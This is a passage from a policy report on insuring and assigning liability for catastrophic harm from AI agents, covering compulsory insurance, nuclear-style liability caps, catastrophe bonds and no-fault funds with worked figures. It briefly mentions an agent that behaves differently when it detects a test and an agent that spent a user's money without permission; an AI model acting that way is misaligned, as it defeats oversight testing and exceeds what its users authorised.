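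OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to European AI regulators as well as the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A company might disclose less if its disclosure could help someone claim damages for a catastrophe that never happened. The proposal would probably need a legal duty to report serious incidents, with penalties that outweigh what a company gains by staying silent.

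### Whether any court or legislature has adopted the idea

No court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's proposal. The closest bill, Rhode Island's SB 358, which he helped design, deals with who is liable for an accident, not with the larger risk behind it. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) explains that the bill would make a model's developer liable if an agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. This would help victims of a near miss win compensation, which they would have to do before a court could consider punitive damages.

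The Future of Life Institute's model bill (Tsalidis) imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe. It would also let a state's attorney general seek civil penalties, but limits these to $5 million per violation unless the case involves critical infrastructure. The Illinois bill would protect developers from liability for the largest harms, so a court would have little basis for making them pay for that risk in advance through punitive damages.

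The idea's supporters are mainly researchers. Weil and colleagues recommend expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic risks that companies cannot insure. Weil told AXRP that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that state legislators are wary of opposing the technology industry. He thinks the proposal would have a better chance if politicians were already considering something more drastic, such as a ban on training more powerful models.

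## Compulsory liability insurance

A developer with $10 billion in assets has little reason to insure itself against the $100 billion disaster in the worked example. Without insurance, it expects to lose $10 million a year, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to its assets. Full cover at a fair premium, equal to the average payout, would cost $100 million a year. The developer would therefore buy full cover only if the law required it to, as most countries require drivers to insure their cars.

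An insurer that must pay the whole loss charges for it in advance. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, so the fair premium falls from $100 million to $20 million. The developer spends $60 million on the precaution and saves $80 million in premiums. It sees that saving on its next bill, even though the disaster may not happen for centuries.

Insurance also rewards precautions that make a disaster smaller. The automatic cut-off described earlier would save the uninsured developer nothing, but it would reduce a fair premium by $80 million a year.

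However, an insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft California policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts let victims recover only $30 billion of the loss, the precaution would reduce the fair premium by $24 million, and the developer would not take it.

### What the premium has to do

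The table shows the developer's expected yearly costs in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the precaution. If a policy covers only part of the loss, the developer would also lose its own $10 billion in a disaster.

| Insurance | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| $2 billion of cover, premium follows the risk | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
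| $20 billion of cover, premium follows the risk | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Full cover, premium follows the risk | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Full cover, premium ignores precautions | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Only full cover with a premium that rises and falls with the risk saves the developer more than the $60 million it would spend to reduce the risk. Even if the insurer recognised only 80 percent of the reduction, the discount would be $64 million, which is still more than the developer would spend.

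If the premium doesn't depend on precautions, insurance can leave the public worse off than no insurance. An uninsured developer with $80 billion in assets saves $64 million a year by taking the precaution, so it has a reason to take it. With full cover at a fixed price, the precaution saves the same developer nothing, so it stops taking it. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to be careful when someone else pays for the loss.

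The insurer must also be able to pay, or the mandate only moves the judgment-proof problem from the developer to the insurer. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion sells a policy covering $100 billion in losses. It can lose only $20 billion, so competition could push its premium down to $20 million a year, and the precaution would lower the premium by only $16 million.

### When insurers make their customers safer

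Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a customer, refuse to cover it until it adopts a safeguard, or pay for research that reduces claims. American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue see such work as a substitute for some regulation. They argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that government regulators have no general advantage in gathering information and do not earn more for doing their job well.

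In a December 2025 article, Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only where something else has already made companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race for market share or overconfidence. Insurance would not make a company safer if the company already bore the full cost of its accidents, and could only weaken its incentive to take care. Even where companies are too careless, insurers must reduce harm by enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

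On this account, insurers are most useful for preventing rare catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers put little pressure on a company to prevent them. Insurers also take more care over a few large policies than over thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. With that much at stake, an insurer cannot afford to sell cover cheaply and learn the risk from claims.

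The liability rule also affects insurers' incentive to prevent accidents, because an insurer can reduce its payouts either by preventing them or by helping customers win in court. Strict liability leaves less to dispute in court, so prevention becomes the better investment. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what its industry normally does. An insurer that covers the whole industry may then prefer to keep that normal practice undemanding, since a safer technique would raise the standard courts apply to all its customers.

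Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would gain from a larger market. He says the company did not fund the research.

Much of the article answers the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers often make customers safer than they would be without insurance. They regard a deductible, such as the first $1 million of a loss, as a lack of insurance rather than something the insurer has done for safety. They also point out that an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a competitor with lower premiums. Trout concedes part of the first point but replies that bearing even a small share of a loss can change customers' behaviour considerably. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, so the disagreement is largely about how common the right conditions are.

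### Lessons from cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data breaches is the closest precedent for insuring AI, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, find it discouraging. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, and when ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

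Insurers mostly assessed a company's security with long questionnaires, which often failed to reveal whether the company had set up its safeguards properly. They avoided closer inspection partly because they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. They therefore based most premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount. The last row of the table in the worked example shows this case.

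Schwarcz and Wolff also describe how insurers' lawyers limited what investigators recorded after an attack, because the records could help someone sue. This reduced liability but also hid which safeguards had failed. An AI developer's insurer would be tempted to do the same after a near miss, when the evidence would be most useful for preventing a disaster.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain safeguards, such as a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can also attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. Such tests should help with faults that testers can provoke, but less with an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test.

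Trout also argues that crude premiums can still restrain risky activity, as long as they rise with the scale of a company's operations. Suppose every deployment like the one in the worked example pays $100 million a year, whatever its safeguards. The developer would rightly cancel a deployment worth $70 million, because running it would cost society at least $80 million. But the developer would also cancel one worth $90 million that was worth running with the precaution, and would run one worth $150 million without the precaution. Crude premiums can therefore reduce the number of deployments, but they give developers no reason to make the remaining agents safer.

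### The record on other risks

The best evidence on compulsory cover comes from the Texas bankruptcy rule for oil and gas drillers, which required them to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Violations fell among small drillers, and Boomhower found that these firms also produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some expensive production stopped altogether, possibly where it had been doing more harm than good. The mandate therefore improved both how carefully firms drilled and how much they drilled.

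Texas insurers had an easier task than an AI insurer would. Sealing an old well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and insurers can learn from the state's many old wells. Studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews give some support for extending the lesson to larger accidents, though only to ones that most insurers could survive, such as a large oil spill. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

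Nuclear power offers a better test of whether insurers can price a disaster they have hardly ever seen. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious reactor accident in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Caution may explain part of their apparent foresight, because an insurer that adds a margin for uncertainty to its premiums will seem to expect more accidents than it does.

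American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs engineers who inspect each plant, and it charges more for plants that do badly. Its ratings broadly match those of the government regulator. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, but the regulator was inspecting the same plants, so the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate. The pool's losses have also always been capped, and the cap has barely risen since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

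Insurers can overlook a risk until it causes large losses, as they did with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month caused about $80 billion in damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

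During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for a surge in deaths. Insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, in some cases because courts rejected their argument that their policies excluded pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know they are covering it, even with poor data.

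He counts cyber insurance as a qualified success. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32.4 percent of premiums that year. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, which moved office work to poorly protected homes. But insurers can profit without making their customers safer. They also stayed profitable by capping or excluding coverage for the worst cyber disasters, the losses that matter most here.

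### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout compares two ways to make AI companies insure and strongly prefers the second.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
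| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the company's own | Only independent insurers with high financial ratings |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers, put little effort into studying the risk and exclude disasters from their policies. The largest technology companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive spreads no risk to outsiders and is unlikely to refuse to cover its parent.

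Under the narrow mandate, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell enough cover. After talking with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He therefore proposes encouraging the leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers don't.

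A mutual gives each developer a reason to monitor the others. If five developers, each with $10 billion, pledged all their assets to cover one another's liabilities, each developer that took the precaution would save the group $40 million a year, five times what it would save on its own. With eight developers, that saving would rise to $64 million, enough to justify the precaution. In practice, no company is likely to risk bankruptcy over its rivals' conduct, so members would agree to a much lower limit on what each must pay.

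The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who know more about their systems than any insurance company does, and pay for safety research that benefits them all. Trout argues that the mutual would be independent enough to enforce standards because no single developer would control its board. But all the members would like low premiums and undemanding rules, and several might be using the same risky methods. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial rating, which would limit underpricing if the rating agencies understood the risk.

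A $2 billion policy would cover 2 percent of a $100 billion disaster. At a fair price, the $60 million precaution would reduce the premium by only $1.6 million a year, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. A higher price could change this. If the premium were 6 percent of the coverage, or $120 million a year, a 50 percent discount would pay for the precaution. But a mutual returns surplus money to its members, which would remove much of the extra charge over time. Trout's mandate is therefore more likely to produce inspections, research and cheap precautions than costly changes aimed at the largest losses.

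### The market in late 2026

Most cover for AI accidents still comes from policies that do not mention AI, an arrangement known as silent AI, but insurers have begun to end it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026), one exclusion applies to any trained model that can create content, including text and computer code. This definition would include most AI agents.

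By November, such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, an industry specialist whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. Other insurers have not changed their wording, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard.

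Start-ups are trying to fill the gap. Harbor, based in San Francisco, raised $10 million in October to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This combines insurance with the kind of continuous monitoring that early cyber insurers lacked. But even if Harbor kept all $10 million in reserve, it could pay only one ten-thousandth of the loss in the worked example.

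The largest liability and property policies are in the low billions, and AI developers cannot buy cover close to the $20 billion limit that Trout gives for one company. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover, because insurers are wary of multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Existing policies also almost always exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, so an insurer might owe nothing if a developer's agent brought down a power grid.

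*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, sets out a plan for a larger market. Its co-authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers build what it calls an AI insurance stack. The stack has eight parts: a shared database of incidents, models of possible catastrophes, standards, contract wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling.

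The plan relies less on past losses than ordinary insurance does, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Insurers would instead test a customer's agents and use the scores to set premiums. They could also make cover conditional on an independent audit against a safety standard. Similarly, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

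Insurers still need to get better at judging how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing their AI agents.

### Many claims from one model

Insurance usually works because accidents happen independently. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of causing a $1 million loss. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and its yearly payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough.

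Now suppose all 1,000 agents use the same model, and the only danger is a 1-in-100 chance each year of a flaw that makes them all fail together. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. If money in reserve earns one percentage point less than it would elsewhere, holding $1 billion costs $10 million a year, which doubles the price of cover. Selling more policies does not help, because each one increases the loss from the same flaw.

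The second case is closer to the real market. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models support more than 80 percent of deployments, and they advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. That would protect insurers but leave deployers uninsured against the failure they are least able to prevent. Deployers could still sue the developer, whose own insurance would then matter more.

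By the same arithmetic, full cover for the $100 billion disaster would be very expensive. The fair premium is $100 million a year, but holding a $100 billion reserve would cost another $1 billion a year on the same assumption. The precaution would still earn an $80 million discount, because the reserve is needed with or without it. But many useful deployments would be unaffordable at that price.

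If insurers suddenly withdrew cover after an AI catastrophe, the economic damage would grow. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers then stopped offering cover, as they did after the September 11 attacks.

### Catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, among other measures, for losses too large for ordinary insurers. Investors put money into a fund and receive interest plus a share of the premium. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes.

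Investors put up the money before the disaster, so victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent. Investors can spread the risk among hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters that are unlikely to happen in the same year, which reduces the cost of holding a reserve. If two developers issued similar bonds and investors demanded a higher return from one, the difference would give the public a rough estimate of the developers' relative safety. On a $1 billion bond that covered only the disaster in the worked example, the precaution would reduce investors' expected loss from $1 million to $200,000 a year.

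Catastrophe bonds are harder to design for AI than for earthquakes. An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude, but no instrument measures an AI disaster, and investors could spend years disputing whether an agent caused a blackout. If the terms are fixed for three years, the price will not rise when the developer releases a riskier model in the second year. Investors value catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely coincide with a fall in the stock market. A disaster caused by a leading AI model would probably lower technology share prices on the same day, so investors who own those shares would want a higher return.

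## Liability caps, industry pools and government backing

American utilities faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when they were deciding whether to build nuclear power plants. Insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a severe accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident and spreads most of that sum across the country's reactor owners. Several proposals for AI borrow from the act. They could provide insurance and compensation that the market will not, but a cap on liability can weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm, just as limited assets can.

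### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and administers the act. The figures in the table come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
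| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not fixed |

The first layer costs an average site about $1.5 million a year. Owners commit to fund the second layer but pay nothing towards it until an accident happens. To protect owners' finances, the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the whole layer would take more than six years.

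No accident has yet required money from the second layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in total, including the cost of lawsuits, the last of which ended in 2003.

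The act would cover much less of a disaster like the one in 2011 at Fukushima, Japan, where three reactors released radiation and the damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident, counting a separate round of payments for each of the three reactors. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the act does not specify where that money would come from.

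### One party to pay

The owner of a nuclear reactor must assume all liability for the damages that courts award to the public after an accident, no matter who caused it, a rule lawyers call channelling. If a faulty valve contributes to a meltdown, victims do not have to work out whether to blame the valve's maker, the plant's designer or the owner. Since 1988 they have also been limited to one kind of claim, a federal "public liability action" that replaces claims under state law, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020).

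After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences and becomes strictly liable. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes the threshold as substantial harm, such as five people hospitalised within 30 days or $5 million of damage outside the plant. Ordinary tort rules still apply to smaller accidents.

Channelling makes better use of a limited supply of insurance. If the owner, the designer and the valve maker each bought $500 million of cover, insurers would have to be ready to pay $1.5 billion for a single accident. With channelling, they can offer the full $1.5 billion of cover to the owner. The drawback is that the valve maker faces little risk of claims from victims, so its care depends on what its contract with the owner requires.

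### Whether a shared bill makes companies police one another

Each owner could have to pay up to $166 million per reactor for another owner's mistake, but this gives owners less reason to watch one another than the amount suggests. Dubin and Rothwell assume that a reactor has a 0.03 percent chance of an accident each year, and that new control-room and emergency equipment would reduce that chance by a tenth. On those assumptions, if one plant installed the equipment, the expected bill for every other reactor would fall by less than $5,000 a year at today's rates.

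Trout points out that Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but the owners created no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. That accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the owners realised they were "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Utilities must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual, and the inspections affect their premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by passing damaging information to the NRC.

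Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it depends on the threat of government action. Companies can also use peer pressure to keep information hidden. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of failings at both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

How the payments are divided among reactors also matters. Every reactor owes the same amount, including the one that had the accident. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, when regulators require the safety equipment but set no deadline, an average owner installs it after 3.8 years. Raising the maximum payment from $5 million to $65 million per reactor shortens this by less than three months. But if plants with the equipment pay 30 percent less than the $65 million, owners install it after about 1.7 years. The exact times depend on assumed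 costs, but the comparison suggests that linking payments to each plant's own risk speeds up installation far more than raising everyone's payments.

### How large the subsidy is

A cap saves reactor owners money even if no accident happens, because they do not have to insure against damage above it. Some defenders of the act have denied that this is a subsidy, since no accident has caused damage above the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes replies in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

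Measuring the subsidy is much harder. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated it from the premiums for the first layer and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They put it at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million under the higher cap Congress set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten. That would reduce the $22 million figure to about $2 million to $6 million.

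The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* uses engineering studies of accident risk instead, and estimates the subsidy at about $600,000. Even ten times that amount would add only about 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant. But it is unclear how the office reached $600,000, because its example, a $500 billion accident occurring three times in every 100 million years, works out at only $15,000 a year.

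Heyes warns against trusting any estimate based on premiums, including his own, because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds. He thinks the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even half a cent would be about $39 million a year for a large reactor, more than any of the estimates for the higher cap, so his range is better read as an admission that he doesn't know the size of the subsidy.

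Heyes has little doubt that a liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, which leaves regulators to do more to prevent them. But a nuclear operator also stands to lose its own plant, so it has a reason to prevent accidents even with a cap. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island was estimated to cost $1 billion, many times what insurers paid to the public. AI developers have less of their own property at risk. An agent that wipes a bank's records may leave the developer's model and data centres intact, so the same cap could weaken safety more in AI than in nuclear power.

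Supporters reply that without a cap there might be no insurance and no industry. Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants if the act lapsed. Heyes accepts that this may be true but argues that an activity is not worth subsidising just because it would otherwise disappear. Congress originally expected the industry to need protection for ten years, but has since extended the act to 2065.

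A better defence of liability caps is that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Trout argues that a legal cap improves on bankruptcy if it is set well above what the company could pay and the company must carry insurance up to the cap. Victims would then receive more than they could collect from a bankrupt company, and the premium would make the company pay for more of the risk.

### Versions for AI

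If liability were capped at $16.3 billion, as it is in nuclear power, the $60 million precaution in the worked example would save even the richest developer only about $13 million a year. The table compares other arrangements for the developer with $10 billion in assets, assuming that premiums and fees rise and fall with the risk.

| Arrangement | Who bears the $100 billion loss | Yearly saving to the developer from the precaution |
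|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Developer $10 billion, victims $90 billion | $8 million |
| Layers like those for nuclear power | Insurer $0.5 billion, five developers $20 billion, government $79.5 billion | $3.6 million |
| High cap with full compulsory insurance | Insurer $100 billion | $80 million |
| State insurer charging a risk-based fee | Developer $10 billion, government $90 billion | $80 million |
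| Rivals cover the excess | Developer $10 billion, rivals $90 billion | $8 million |

Trout and colleagues suggest adapting the layered nuclear liability scheme to AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare such a scheme, with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers share a $20 billion pool equally, the one that causes the disaster pays $4 billion, plus the premium for its private cover. Without the scheme, it would lose its whole $10 billion. The scheme therefore compensates victims much better but cuts the developer's incentive to prevent a disaster by more than half.

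The government could attach conditions to its backing, such as security requirements or contributions towards the cost. CSIS would introduce the backing in stages, because setting the layers sensibly requires data on AI incidents. It also wants the law to define in advance which disasters qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, in a dispute that involved about $1.4 billion and lasted until 2024.

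Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could claim only against the developer, which would have to carry insurance. A cap of $200 billion would be high enough to cover the whole loss in the worked example, and an insurer that had to pay all of it would fully reward the developer for taking the precaution.

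That insurer would be hard to find, since developers cannot yet buy even $20 billion of cover. The cap also removes any reward for making a disaster less severe if the loss would still exceed the cap. A safeguard that reduced a loss from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save the developer and its insurer nothing, because both losses are above the $200 billion cap.

**The state as insurer.** Trout proposes that the government insure losses too large for any private insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Suppose the government covers the $90 billion that the developer in the example cannot pay. A fee equal to the expected payout would average $90 million a year without the precaution and $18 million with it. The $72 million saving, together with the $8 million reduction in the developer's own expected losses, would lead it to buy the precaution. Because the developer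 pays beforehand, the incentive works for losses of any size, and the fee could even reflect the risk of human extinction.

All this depends on how the government sets the fee. It used to charge nuclear plants for similar backing at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so running a reactor more safely did not lower its owner's fee.

Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If they predict that 10 percent will call a disaster likely, and 25 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as enough of the others are honest. Developers would still want a low fee, so the government could ignore a developer's own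 answers when setting that developer's fee, and would fine experts who colluded.

The plan could still repeat the nuclear mistake, because Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. The precaution in the example, closer monitoring and tighter limits on access, wouldn't lower that fee because it doesn't change how much computing power the model needed. Developers would also pay before deciding how carefully to run the agent. A yearly fee that fell once inspectors confirmed a safeguard would give them a better reason to adopt it.

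Trout would use some of the money to match developers' contributions to safety research. Projects with more contributors would receive more generous matching. Under the standard formula, a project given $1 million by each of nine developers would end up with $81 million in total funding, while a project given $9 million by a single developer would receive no public money.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers pay any damages that the responsible developer cannot. American states use a similar arrangement to protect customers when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. These figures are poor measures of precaution, so a developer could not reduce its share by monitoring its agents better, although it could do so by shrinking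 its AI business.

The developer that causes the disaster still loses everything it owns first, so its incentive stays the same. But its rivals would together save an expected $72 million a year if it took the precaution, so they could pay it the $52 million needed to make the precaution worthwhile and still gain. If four rivals shared the bill equally, each would save only $18 million, so none would pay the $52 million alone. They would have to agree to pay together and be able to check that the developer kept to the agreement. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from competition law, and expects companies to share safety tools or form a mutual.

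Checks by rivals could also catch honest mistakes. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one will release it is 40 percent. But the nuclear industry's slow start suggests that having to pay only after a disaster may not be enough to make companies check on one another. Trout prefers a mutual partly because its members pay premiums in advance.

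Rivals may also be unable to pay. Four companies with $10 billion each could contribute only $40 billion, which would leave victims $50 billion short and all five developers bankrupt. Friedman considers letting the responsible developer survive if its collapse would set back safety work or transfer its technology to a more reckless owner. That would weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. If it expected to keep half its assets, the precaution would save it $4 million a year instead of $8 million.

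### No-fault funds

A government can also compensate victims without asking who was at fault. The United States has done this for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, after lawsuits led some manufacturers to leave the market. People with a listed injury that appears within a set time after vaccination do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that it caused the injury. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. The rate is the same however safe the vaccine is, so the tax gives manufacturers no reason to make vaccines safer.

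Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) presents no-fault schemes as a way to compensate people quickly for harm caused by AI agents. They seem well suited to losses too small to justify a lawsuit. In one of Haykel's examples, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

A fund for very large losses would need public credit, since one that collected $100 million a year would take 1,000 years to save $100 billion. If the fund replaced lawsuits, its effect on safety would depend on how contributions were set. As with insurance premiums, a flat contribution would give the developer in the worked example no reason to buy the precaution. The developer would have a reason if buying it cut the contribution from $100 million to $20 million a year.

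## Liability alongside safety regulation

Liability, insurance and compensation funds all use money to influence how careful a company is. A government can instead order developers to take a precaution and check that they have before any harm occurs. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches with four tests: whether companies or the government knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

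### Shavell's four tests

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about their risks than the government does. A regulator that cannot tell developers apart has to set one rule for all. Suppose it requires the $60 million precaution from the worked example. For a developer whose agents could cause a loss of only $50 billion, the precaution prevents $40 million of expected harm a year, so the rule wastes $20 million. For a developer whose agents could cause a $200 billion loss, the rule omits a second precaution, at $12 million a year, that would also be worth buying. A strictly liable developer that could pay for the whole loss would choose the right precautions in both cases.

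AI developers may misjudge the danger of their systems, even though they know far more about them than regulators do. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. Under liability, the companies keenest to release new models may be those that most underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer could pay the full $100 billion but believes the yearly chance of disaster without the precaution is 1 in 2,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. It expects the precaution to save only $40 million a year, so it decides against it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that regulation does better than liability when the government knows of a danger that companies greatly underestimate.

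Companies' limited ability to pay for a disaster favours regulation, because a regulator can punish a company for a missing precaution before a disaster happens. The developer with $10 billion in assets saves only $8 million a year in expected damages by taking the precaution. If inspectors had a 1-in-2 chance each year of noticing that it was missing, a $120 million fine would cost the developer an average of $60 million a year. That is enough to make the precaution worth buying, and the developer could easily pay the fine. A regulator could also forbid the release, which works even on a company with no money.

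Liability is weaker when companies can expect to escape lawsuits. Shavell mentions illnesses that are hard to trace to a cause, and harm spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large losses because they consider full liability unfair. Other harms would never lead to a successful claim. In an example from Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024), a developer publishes information that helps weaker competitors catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. If one of them then caused a disaster, the victims could not realistically hold the developer that published the information liable.

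Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors work every year. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) makes this argument for negligence in particular. Suppose inspections cost $5 million a year, lawsuits after the disaster would cost $2 billion, and the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 5,000. The lawsuits then cost an average of only $400,000 a year. The difference matters little here, though, because the precaution has a net benefit of $20 million a year and would still be worth requiring after the government paid for inspections.

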